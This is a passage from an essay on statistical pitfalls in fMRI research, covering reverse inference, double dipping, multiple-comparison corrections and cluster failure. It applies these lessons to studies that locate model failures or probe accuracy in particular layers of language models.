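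Neurosynth's creator, Yarkoni, disagreed in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). He accepted that parts of the region respond preferentially to pain, and admitted that he had once put the region's label in the wrong place. But a z-score measures how confident we can be that a link exists, not how strong it is, and that confidence depends partly on the number of studies. When Yarkoni ranked terms by strength, words other than "pain" usually came first. At one spot, "experiencing" scored 86 percent, "pain" 82 and "empathic" 81. Lieberman and Eisenberger had preferred z-scores because a word that appears in few papers can get an inflated percentage by chance. That is a real problem, but as Yarkoni replied, the remedy is to withhold judgment about rare words until there is more data.

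Yarkoni also pointed to a bias that a larger database wouldn't remove. Experimenters can easily cause intense pain in a scanner, but most emotion experiments use pictures that upset people only mildly. Even if the region played the same part in both, it would seem more involved in pain because the pain was more intense than the emotion.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016) found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of one of the seven pain spots. They sorted the first 240 by topic using their titles and abstracts, and only 12 percent of those were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a 2018 review, lists this alongside their figures for attention (19 percent), emotion (12), memory (12) and language (8).

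Most of the gap between 82 percent and 12 percent comes from the prior. Neurosynth calculates its percentages as though half of all papers used the word, but only 410 of the 10,903 studies, or 3.8 percent, counted as pain studies. At even odds, an 82 percent result implies a Bayes factor of about 4.6. With a prior of 3.8 percent, the same Bayes factor gives 15 percent, close to what Wager and colleagues found by hand at a different spot.

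Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) called for "fair priors" in *Reply to Wager et al*. They had a point, since attention may rank above pain in the hand count simply because more people study attention. But even with equal priors, the evidence doesn't show that the region is selective for pain. A Bayes factor between 3 and 5 is moderate evidence for pain, and other terms have similar Bayes factors at the same spots. If the region had been selective enough to give a Bayes factor of 100, around 80 percent of the studies in the hand count would have been about pain.

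Wager and colleagues also questioned whether a region this large should be described in one word. It contains roughly 550 million neurons, and recordings from individual cells show that only a small minority respond to pain. Others fire during foraging, attention, movement or the expectation of a reward.

### Better uses of the same evidence

One defence of reverse inference is that scientists need some way to come up with hypotheses. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak form, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong form, which gives a reason to accept it. For example, activity in the striatum is a good reason to design an experiment on whether people enjoy punishing cheats. The strong form has a further weakness, which philosophers call the "best of a bad lot" problem. The right explanation may not be on the researcher's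 list, in which case even the best one listed is wrong.

A researcher can also avoid the problem of selectivity by comparing two specific theories. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) illustrates this with recognition memory. People sometimes remember the moment they saw a word and sometimes just know that they have seen it. One theory holds that these judgments reflect different amounts of a single quantity, memory strength, and another holds that they draw on two different processes. Henson and colleagues found that a region at the back of the cingulate responded more to remembered words, while a region in the right frontal lobe responded more to words that people merely knew. Both regions responded more to remembered and known words than to new ones. If the judgments differed only in memory strength, activity in both regions should have changed in the same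 direction, so the result favoured the two-process theory. The argument didn't require either region to have only one function.

In a second experiment, people rated how confident they were that a word was old or new, and the frontal region responded most when confidence was low, whichever answer they gave. Its activity seemed to reflect checking the decision. The theory of a single memory strength could therefore still hold if it included a checking step. Henson concluded that such comparisons always depend on which theories are being compared, since somebody can propose a third.

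The same approach works in Bayesian terms. To compare two hypotheses, one needs to know only how likely the observed activity would be under each, in the task being performed. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, accept that claims limited in this way may be feasible. If we know that a person is reading, a pattern of activity might well show that they are decoding letters, even if it would mean something else during a card game.

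Large-scale decoding tries to build this context into the calculation. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, trained a model on more than 11,000 studies to find 200 topics, each pairing a location in the brain with a set of words. Researchers can shift the model's priors by giving it a description of the experiment before it decodes a scan. The model can then link activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus to language in one study and to emotional control in another. However, only about half of the topics were clearly interpretable, and the model still learned from the words in abstracts, which imperfectly record what the participants were thinking.

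In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) used actual scans instead of words. They collected almost 7,000 activation maps from 837 people in 30 studies, labelled each with what the person saw, heard or did, and trained classifiers to recover the labels. To check that the classifiers hadn't just learned the quirks of particular experiments, they repeatedly held out three whole studies for testing. The classifiers could recover labels from these studies too. This is good evidence that reverse inference can work, but most of the labels were simple, such as faces, digits or the left hand, and much easier to recover than "disgust at a politician" would be.

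### The same argument about layers

The argument about grammar in a language model has Poldrack's three steps: in this study, a statistic was abnormal in the early layers when the model failed; in other studies, early layers handled syntax; therefore, the failure was syntactic. Even if early layers do handle syntax, they also process every other part of every prompt, so a rare name or a long number might make the same statistic abnormal. Testing the inference requires comparing how often the statistic is abnormal in syntactic failures with how often it is abnormal in other failures.

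A test along Henson's lines would start with two hypotheses about why a model gets a question wrong, such as which of several countries is not a member of an organisation. The model may ignore the "not", or it may not know who the members are. If it ignores the "not", it should usually name a member, and it should do well when asked for a member instead. If it lacks the facts, it should do badly on both versions. The researcher can then check whether the early-layer statistic separates the questions where the model ignores the "not" from those where it lacks the facts. If it does, that would be some evidence that the statistic tracks trouble with negation, whatever else early layers do.

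The broader claim, that a high value in some layer indicates failure of any kind, needs a similar comparison. Define the layer's selectivity for failure as

selectivity = P(statistic is high | the model fails) / P(statistic is high | the model succeeds)

where "high" means above a threshold set in advance. A value of 1 means that the statistic carries no information about failure. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts, of which the model gets 200 wrong.

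| | High when the model fails | High when it succeeds | Selectivity | Chance of failure when high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) | 1.06 | 180 of 860 (21%) |
| Layer 20 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 6 | 60 of 100 (60%) |

A paper that examined only failures could correctly report that 90 percent of them show an abnormally high value at layer 3, and a chart of that percentage by layer would peak there. Yet such a value raises the chance of failure only from 20 percent to 21 percent. Layer 20 looks normal in most failures, but a high value there is much stronger evidence of failure. The pooled curve in *SYMLoc* can't provide the figures for either column.

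More data could make the layer 3 result look more impressive, but it would not make layer 3 more useful. With 10,000 failures and 10,000 successes, the difference between 90 and 85 percent would have a z-score of nearly 11, close to the highest z-score for pain in the cingulate, which was 12.

We should expect low selectivity from a unit as large as a layer. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads and more than 11,000 neurons in its MLP, and all of them run on every token. Suppose one head in a layer is high in 60 percent of failures and 10 percent of successes, a selectivity of 6. The other 31 heads are each high on a random 5 percent of prompts, regardless of the outcome. We count the layer as high whenever at least one of its heads is. The chance that none of the other 31 heads is high is 0.95³¹, or about 0.20, so the layer is high in 1 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 92 percent of failures and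 1 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 82 percent of successes. Its selectivity is only 1.12, much as the Bayes factor for Broca's area fell when Poldrack widened the cube. Averaging over the heads would also dilute the signal, by an amount that depends on how strongly each head responds.

Smaller units can therefore be more informative, which fits the finding that fewer than 0.1 percent of neurons were enough to detect many wrong answers. But a small unit isn't automatically selective, and a model has a great many to search. Poldrack also suggested that several regions together might be more selective than any one alone. For a network, this would mean looking at the pattern across layers instead of the layer with the highest value.

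Researchers who study neural networks have a large practical advantage over those who study brains. Poldrack needed 749 published papers to estimate how often Broca's area is active when language is not involved, and he had to accept other people's choices about what to test and report. Anyone who can compute a layer statistic on a network's failures can also compute it on its successes and on thousands of prompts about other subjects.

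A layer that is highly selective for a failure might still not cause it. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe frontal activity that rises when people take longer to respond. The activity might slow the response, but the fMRI signal also builds up while a region stays active, so a slow response could instead raise the signal. Similarly, a layer in a network might respond strongly whenever the model's answer is uncertain. That response could predict mistakes very well even if no later layer used it, in which case switching it off would not change any of the wrong answers.

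## Choosing a layer and testing it on the same data

A researcher who measures how well each layer separates failures from successes will usually report the best layer's score, using the same prompts to choose the layer and to score it. Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for selecting a location and measuring the effect there with the same data. Double dipping exaggerates the effect at the chosen location and can produce an apparent effect from pure noise.

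For *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42 percent) contained at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and testing, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result.

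### Decoding random numbers

Their first demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers asked whether activity in part of the temporal lobe reflected the type of object, the judgment, or both. They first used all the data to find voxels that responded differently to any two conditions, and split the data only afterward. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the object type and the judgment with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

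Then they replaced the scans with random numbers and got equally good results. Among many voxels of noise, some will happen to differ between conditions in the same way in both halves of the data, and the selection step had picked those. When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the classifier still identified the object type about 75 percent of the time but could no longer identify the judgment.

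Probe studies can go wrong in the same way. A researcher can keep the test prompts separate from the training prompts and still use the test data twice, first to pick the layer with the highest accuracy and then to report that layer's accuracy.

### A real region with an exaggerated effect

Double dipping also distorts results when the chosen region is truly active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a block of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, then added noise. They searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, using a strict threshold corrected for the number of voxels tested, and found the right region. They then compared A with B inside that region, where the true difference was zero. The difference came out significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about 5 expected from a sound test.

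A simpler invented case shows why. Suppose every voxel in a region has a true response of 2, and noise pushes half the readings up to 3 and the other half down to 1. A threshold of 2.5 selects only the voxels that read 3. All of them are truly active, so the search has made no false discoveries, but their average reading is 50% higher than the true response. A second scan of the same voxels would average about 2.

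In the simulation, some voxels at the edge of the region passed the threshold because noise had raised their response to A. Their responses to B had no such upward bias, so A appeared stronger than B.

### The dispute over brains and personality

The argument became heated when *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) challenged a group of well-known findings. Many papers had reported correlations above 0.8 between people's scores on a psychological scale and activity in a brain region. In one, whose authors included Eisenberger and Lieberman, distress at being left out of a game correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate across 13 people.

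Vul and colleagues thought such figures were too high to be believable. Random error in either measurement weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A measure's reliability is how well it correlates with itself when repeated. Reliability rarely exceeds 0.8 for personality scales or 0.7 for voxel readings, so even a perfect underlying link should produce an observed correlation of only about 0.75.

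Vul and colleagues sent questions about 55 papers and got answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had computed the correlation at every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels alone. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from this group. To show that this method can produce high correlations from noise, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 random voxels. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.7 to pass a threshold of p < 0.01, so the reported correlation will be high whatever the true correlation is. They also applied the method to 3,315 New York stocks over 10 trading days and found a set whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

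Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that searching the whole brain for reliable correlations is a valid single-step test. They accepted that the correlations reported afterwards tend to be too high, but estimated the bias at about 0.12 from the survey's own data. That estimate is probably too low if it treats the survey's sound analyses as a benchmark. As Vul and colleagues had pointed out, those correlations are inflated too, because journals mostly publish significant results and in a small sample only a large correlation is significant. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called Vul and colleagues' critique overstated and said its sound points were already familiar.

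Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples. Suppose a study has 20 people and the true correlation is 0.4 in each of ten regions chosen in advance. At a threshold of p < 0.005, only correlations of about 0.6 or more are significant. The study has a 13 percent chance of detecting the effect in any one region, and the correlations it detects average 0.69. They are inflated even though the regions were chosen in advance, because reporting only the significant results is also a form of selection.

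Yarkoni also described how a weak effect spread over half the brain could look strong and local. If the true correlation were 0.3 everywhere in that half, a study of 20 people would probably find only one or two small regions, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80. The researcher would then wrongly report that those regions were specialised.

Five people from different sides of the dispute, including Vul, Nichols and Poldrack, later set out their shared views in Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues' *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They concluded that estimates from double dipping do not usefully measure an effect's size, and that researchers should never draw statistical inferences from them. They thought slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They disagreed about whether to print such estimates. Nichols would allow them with a clear label,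 while Vul saw no good reason to show a number that can only mislead. All five wanted researchers to keep exploring their data, provided they use new data to confirm what they find.

### What larger samples revealed

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects to estimate how large these correlations are. They related brain structure and connectivity to measures such as cognitive ability and mental health. In the strictly cleaned data from one project, with 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16.

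They then drew smaller samples from the same data. At 25 people, a typical size for an imaging study, the 99 percent interval around a correlation was plus or minus 0.52. Two such studies could therefore find strong effects in opposite directions when the true effect was close to zero. Even with 1,964 people in each half of the data, the top 1 percent of correlations were on average 78 percent too high. A stricter significance threshold made replication less likely, because the correlations that pass it in an underpowered study tend to be the most inflated.

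These results concern differences between people. Marek and colleagues note that effects are often much larger in comparisons within the same person and in studies of brain damage. Spisak, Bingel and Wager argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023) that models combining signals from many regions can replicate with fewer people.

### The best of 32 layers

The best layer in a language model is also the maximum of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a researcher trains a probe at each to predict whether the model will answer wrongly. The researcher tests the probes on 100 prompts, half of them failures. No layer carries any useful information, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50 percent. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution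 lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so we should expect the best layer to score about

50 + 2.07 × 5 ≈ 60 percent.

If the researcher had chosen that layer beforehand, 60 right answers out of 100 would look like a finding, because a probe that guesses at random scores that high less than 3 percent of the time. But with 32 such probes guessing independently, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one scores that high.

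Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates real effects. If every layer had a true accuracy of 80 percent, the best would score about 88 percent. The inflation grows with the number of places searched. With a separate probe on each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads, each performing at chance independently of the others, the best would score about 66 percent.

Layers aren't independent, however, because neighbouring layers read nearly the same residual stream, so their probes tend to get the same prompts right and wrong. If the test prompts happen to be easy for every layer, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any one layer stand out. On average, only luck that the layers don't share inflates the highest score. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess is about √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the layers were independent.

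| Correlation between layers' errors | Expected best score, 100 prompts | Expected best score, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 54.6% | 51.5% |
| 0.95 | 52.3% | 50.7% |

In a real model, the correlation is higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones, so no single row of the table will fit exactly. Still, the table suggests that selection bias is often only a few points. This is too small to explain a probe's 90 percent accuracy, but it could easily explain why one layer scores 3 points higher than another.

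Yarkoni's point about weak, widespread effects applies here too. Suppose probes have a true accuracy of 55 percent at every layer, and the researcher counts a layer as informative if its probe gets at least 65 of 100 prompts right. A probe that was only guessing would do that about twice in 1,000 tries. Each layer has just under a 3 percent chance of passing, so on average about one layer in 32 will pass. The researcher would report an accuracy of 65 percent or more at one layer, when the true accuracy is 55 percent at all of them.

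### How certain is the location of a peak?

Papers often give an error bar for the best layer's score but not for which layer is best. A claim about where a failure originates depends on the layer's position, so that position needs its own measure of uncertainty.

Resampling the prompts is one way to estimate how stable the peak layer is. Each resample draws 100 prompts at random from the 100 test prompts, allowing repeats, and keeps each prompt's results at all 32 layers together. Scoring every layer on a thousand resamples shows how often each one scores highest. If layer 15 does so in 90 percent of resamples, the peak is fairly stable. If the top layer varies between 9 and 20, the data only support placing the peak somewhere in the middle layers.

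In an invented example, layer 15 gets 85 of 100 prompts right and layer 14 gets 83. They disagree on 12 prompts, of which layer 15 gets 7 right and layer 14 gets 5. In resampled sets of prompts, layer 15 scores higher about 67 percent of the time, layer 14 scores higher about 23 percent of the time, and they tie in the rest. If the comparison included 30 other layers, layer 15 would rank first even less often. The narrow lead that Yocam and colleagues found for layer 15 in LLaMA 3-8B needs the same resampling check.

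Researchers should resample independent units. If each question appears in three formats, as in *SYMLoc*, the unit is the question, and its three versions should be drawn together. Otherwise the procedure treats three related results as independent evidence, and the peak looks more stable than it is. When the layer statistic comes from a trained probe, the choice of training examples also adds uncertainty, and measuring it requires retraining the probes for each resample.

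Resampling also tends to favor the layer that was originally chosen. A layer that scored well by chance on the first 100 prompts keeps that advantage, because every new set is drawn from those same prompts. A stricter check is to split the prompts into two halves and see whether the same layer scores highest in both. If all 32 layers were equally good and their errors independent, that would happen about once in 32 tries.

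Resampling would add little for the early peak in *SYMLoc*, which appeared in several models and is probably not an accident of sampling. It would help more with the two LLaMA models in which Singh and colleagues found very different best layers for the same task. The models might really differ, or both might have nearly flat curves across layers. The share of resamples in which each layer comes out best would help distinguish these explanations.

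### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure its score on another. A probe study then needs three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer and one to test it. Splitting the prompts this way makes the final score less precise, because fewer prompts are left for the test. If a researcher has 200 prompts left after training and uses half of them to choose the layer, the standard deviation of the final score at 50 percent accuracy rises from 3.5 points to 5. The score is unbiased, but the chosen layer may still not be the best one.

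Cross-validation wastes less data. The researcher holds out a small part of the prompts, chooses the layer using the rest, tests it on the held-out part, and repeats until every prompt has been used for testing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone from scratch in each round. This takes more computing, and the chosen layer may differ between rounds. The final score therefore measures the whole procedure of choosing and using a layer, which is fine for building a detector but makes the score harder to use as evidence about one particular layer, such as layer 15.

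The sets must also be separate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against putting alternate images from one scanner run into different sets, because noise carries over from each image to the next. Putting near-identical prompts in both sets would cause the same problem. Testing on new prompts can show that a result holds for other prompts in the same model, but a claim about transformers in general must be tested on other models.

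A researcher can instead fix the layer in advance, from theory or an earlier study, and use every prompt for the test. But the test may miss an effect that appears in a different layer than expected. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, describe a similar problem in scalp recordings of brain waves. The same team ran two experiments with very similar designs, and one of the peaks came about 200 milliseconds later in the second. A time window fixed from the first experiment would have missed it. A layer chosen from one model may be just as wrong for a model with a different depth or training.

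Bowman and colleagues recommend choosing the location from an average over all conditions, then testing the difference between conditions there. For a language model, this would mean finding the layer where a statistic's average over all runs is highest, then comparing failing and succeeding runs at that layer. The average has to count every run equally. With 200 failures and 800 successes, for example, the failures' mean is noisier because it comes from fewer runs. If the researcher averages the two means with equal weight, the chosen layer will often be one where noise has raised the failures' mean, which creates a false difference.

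Weighting the means by the number of runs, 0.2 for failures and 0.8 for successes, removes the bias. If individual runs have a variance of 1 in both groups, the covariance between the weighted average and the difference is

0.2 × (1/200) − 0.8 × (1/800) = 0.

A researcher can choose the layer with the highest average statistic across all cases, then use the same data to test whether failures and successes differ there. Suppose there are 200 failures and 800 successes. If every case counts equally in the average, the average is uncorrelated with the difference between the groups. This assumes that the statistic varies equally in both groups, which the researcher should check. If the two group means are weighted equally instead, the covariance is proportional to 0.5/200 − 0.5/800, which is above zero, so choosing the layer biases the test. Averaging across all cases uses all the data, but it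 will overlook a layer where failures and successes differ while the overall average is low.

The last option is to report every layer. Chen and Chin did this in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (May 2026), after calling it "opportunistic" to report only each model's peak. They trained a probe at every layer of 13 models to estimate how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. They compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The probe's estimate of the distance between "what" and "him" or "he" changed from the first question to each of the other two. These two changes peaked at different layers in all 13 models.

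That result could mean that the two effects truly peak at different depths, or that the peaks are unstable. If both peaks fell at random layers, we would expect only about 0.4 matches in 13 models, so finding none is unsurprising either way. Chen and Chin resampled their sentences to measure the uncertainty of some effect sizes, but not of the peaks' locations.

They report the share of layers at which an effect is significant in the predicted direction, after correcting for the number of tests, rather than the peak. The change from the first question to the third met this standard at 94 percent of layers in the median model and at 63 percent in the lowest. Reporting the share protects against picking a layer that looks good by chance, but it doesn't show precisely where the effect is strongest. The share also depends on the sample size, since with enough sentences even a tiny effect becomes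 significant. Because neighbouring layers are so alike, agreement across 30 layers is much weaker evidence than 30 independent confirmations.

For one experiment, they did have to choose a layer. They used activation patching to replace the activations at the main verb with those from another sentence, and measured how the distances between words changed. They measured this around the layer where the effect had been largest before patching, rather than where patching changed it most, which avoids the most direct form of double dipping. But they reported the largest significant change within a band of up to three layers, and the largest of three equally good independent estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With 1,000 sets of sentences, that excess should be small.

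## False positives and what a layer statistic should be compared with

A researcher who chooses a layer on one set of prompts and tests it on another avoids double dipping, but can still get a false positive by running many tests or by comparing the result with the wrong baseline. Neuroscientists learned this from several well-known studies, each of which exposed a different mistake.

### A dead salmon

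For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They used standard software to compare the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

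If the data were only noise, about one voxel in a thousand would pass that threshold, or about 8 in this search. Finding 16 isn't surprising either, because noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to come in clumps.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with two corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole search (the familywise error rate), and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported (the false discovery rate). No voxels remained significant with either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 percent.

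The mistake was leaving out a correction that all the major software packages already offered. In a fuller paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* used one, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. Many of the others relied on rules of thumb, such as a stricter threshold plus a minimum cluster size. The omission was slow to disappear. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41 percent of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

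### Scans without a task

A correction works only if its model of the noise is accurate. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, checked this with scans of 396 healthy people who were not doing any task. They invented the timing of a task and used three popular software packages to search for brain areas that responded to it. In other runs, they split people into two groups at random and looked for differences. Any significant result was therefore a false positive. They ran almost 2 million analyses, and the published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), reports 3 million.

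At the usual setting, 5 percent of the analyses should have produced a false positive. The rate was at or below that level when the software tested each voxel separately, but it reached 60 percent when the software tested clusters of voxels.

A cluster test first keeps every voxel that passes a lenient threshold, such as p < 0.01, and groups the adjoining ones. It then reports the groups that are larger than noise would normally produce. That size depends on how quickly the correlation between voxels fades with distance. The software modeled the correlation as a bell curve, but in real scans the curve had a much longer tail. Noise therefore produced bigger clusters than the formula allowed for, and the software reported them as brain activity. A stricter first threshold of p < 0.001 leaves only small clusters, for which the tail matters less, and the error rates were much lower.

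Eklund and colleagues also tested a popular rule of thumb, a threshold of p < 0.001 with a minimum cluster volume of 80 cubic millimetres. The salmon's cluster, at 81 cubic millimetres, was just above that minimum. With all but one of the software tools, the rule produced a false cluster in 50 to 90 percent of analyses.

A permutation test did much better. The researcher shuffles people between the two groups, recalculates the map and records the largest cluster, then repeats this many times. A real cluster counts as significant only if it is larger than the largest cluster in 95 percent of the shuffles. The test requires no assumption about smoothness, because the shuffled maps have the same smoothness as the real one.

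*Cluster failure* originally questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies (Reimers 2016, *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*). Nichols soon regretted the number, and the journal published a correction. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting and that 13,000 had used no correction for multiple comparisons. Nichols added that strong effects would probably survive a better analysis, but results that had barely passed the threshold might be noise.

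Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster test fails only when the first threshold is too lenient, and that the underlying theory predicts this failure. That narrows the problem considerably, but Nichols noted that error rates at the stricter threshold were still almost always above 5 percent.

Another critic, Slotnick, objected that resting people have organised brain activity, so their scans aren't true null data. The team answered in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017). Much of their evidence doesn't depend on this dispute, because it comes from comparing two random groups of healthy people. The groups should have the same resting activity on average, yet the cluster tests found differences between them far too often.

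The critics were partly right about the one-group analyses. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) gave each person a different invented task, and the software's error rates did not fall. But in scans from one site, Oulu, the signal near a large vein sometimes followed the invented task, so even the permutation test produced too many false positives until the researchers cleaned the data. A dataset that lacks the effect of interest can still contain other real patterns.

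### Seventy teams and one dataset

To study the choices that researchers make during an analysis, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles (*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*). Each team answered nine questions about whether activity in a certain region was significantly related to some feature of the gamble. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

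The shares listed in *The Failure of Blobology* imply that 59 of the 70 teams said yes to one question, 26 to another, and only 4 to a third. Nobody knew the right answers, so we can't tell from these figures which teams were wrong. But a reader who saw only one team's answer would have been too confident in it.

*Go Figure* points out that a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps before applying thresholds. Much of the disagreement arose when teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers. Two laboratories with nearly identical curves across layers could disagree in the same way if one reported the peak, at layer 15, and the other reported the first layer above some threshold, layer 9. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't prevent this. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several reasonable analyses and reporting them all.

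### Thirty-two tests on one residual stream

Suppose a researcher tests each of a model's 32 layers for a difference between failing and succeeding runs, using a threshold of 0.05, and there is no difference at any layer. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

If there are no real effects, 32 tests at a threshold of 0.05 will produce 1.6 false alarms on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent.

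But neighbouring layers aren't independent, because each passes on most of the residual stream it received. As an extreme case, suppose the layers form four blocks of eight, and every layer in a block always gives the same result. There are then only four independent tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, but each false alarm covers eight layers in a row.

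A reader who assumed the layers were independent would calculate the chance of eight particular layers all passing as 0.05⁸, about 4 in 100 billion, when the true chance is 5 percent. The fMRI software underestimated how far noise spreads through the brain, which is a milder version of the same mistake. A band of significant layers, such as 12 to 19, is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

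The Bonferroni correction is valid here but too strict. In the four-block example, a threshold of 0.0125 (0.05/4) would be enough. Bennett and colleagues make the same point about voxels and warn that an unnecessarily strict threshold misses real effects.

With a permutation test, the researcher doesn't have to guess how strongly the layers are correlated. The researcher shuffles the labels "failed" and "succeeded" among the prompts, recalculates the difference at all 32 layers, and records the largest one. After a thousand shuffles, the real peak counts as significant if it exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled peaks. To test whether a band of eight layers is surprisingly long, the researcher can record the longest band in each shuffle instead. As with resampling, the researcher should keep versions of the same question together when shuffling.

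### Film reviews in an untrained network

Salmon-like results also occur in artificial networks, and correction doesn't always remove them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised), Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an early transformer from Google, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main directions in which its activations varied correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

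The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading, because the photographs left no trace in the fish's brain, while the text does pass through an untrained network. Random weights turn each word into an arbitrary but consistent pattern of numbers, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. Correcting for many tests might remove some chance correlations, but it shouldn't remove the probe's success, because the activations contain information about the words. That success doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

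In a larger experiment, Méloux and colleagues used 1,000 sentences to compare the trained BERT with 100 untrained copies, each with different random weights. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the untrained copies, although the difference grew in later layers. A study that compared its probes only with guessing would have reported that BERT represents sentiment at every layer.

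The same test gave a different result for grammar. When probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, they were most accurate in the trained model's middle layers. Only those layers did significantly better than the untrained copies, and their advantage over the copies was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

They also repeated part of an earlier study that predicted places' latitude and longitude from a model's activations on their names. In a small model called Pythia-160m, most of the location information was available before the first layer ran. The starting vectors for the words explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Passing them through randomly weighted layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained layers improved it slightly and clearly outperformed the random ones by the end of the network.

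### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues sort the ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong into four kinds.

- Estimation error: the data are too few or too noisy, so the result differs from what unlimited data would show.
- Poor fit, or misspecification: none of the explanations the researcher considered describes the network well.
- Non-identifiability: several explanations fit the evidence equally well.
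- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measured one quantity and made a claim about another.

Correcting for multiple tests addresses only part of the first kind. It limits how often chance produces a "significant" layer, but it doesn't locate the peak more precisely, which requires more prompts.

Poor fit is easy to miss in layer studies because some layer always scores best. Suppose a researcher assumes that a failure begins in a single layer and finds that restoring layer 15 repairs 12 percent of wrong answers, more than restoring any other layer. "The failure begins in layer 15" still describes the other 88 percent poorly. Researchers can make this visible by reporting how much the best explanation leaves unexplained.

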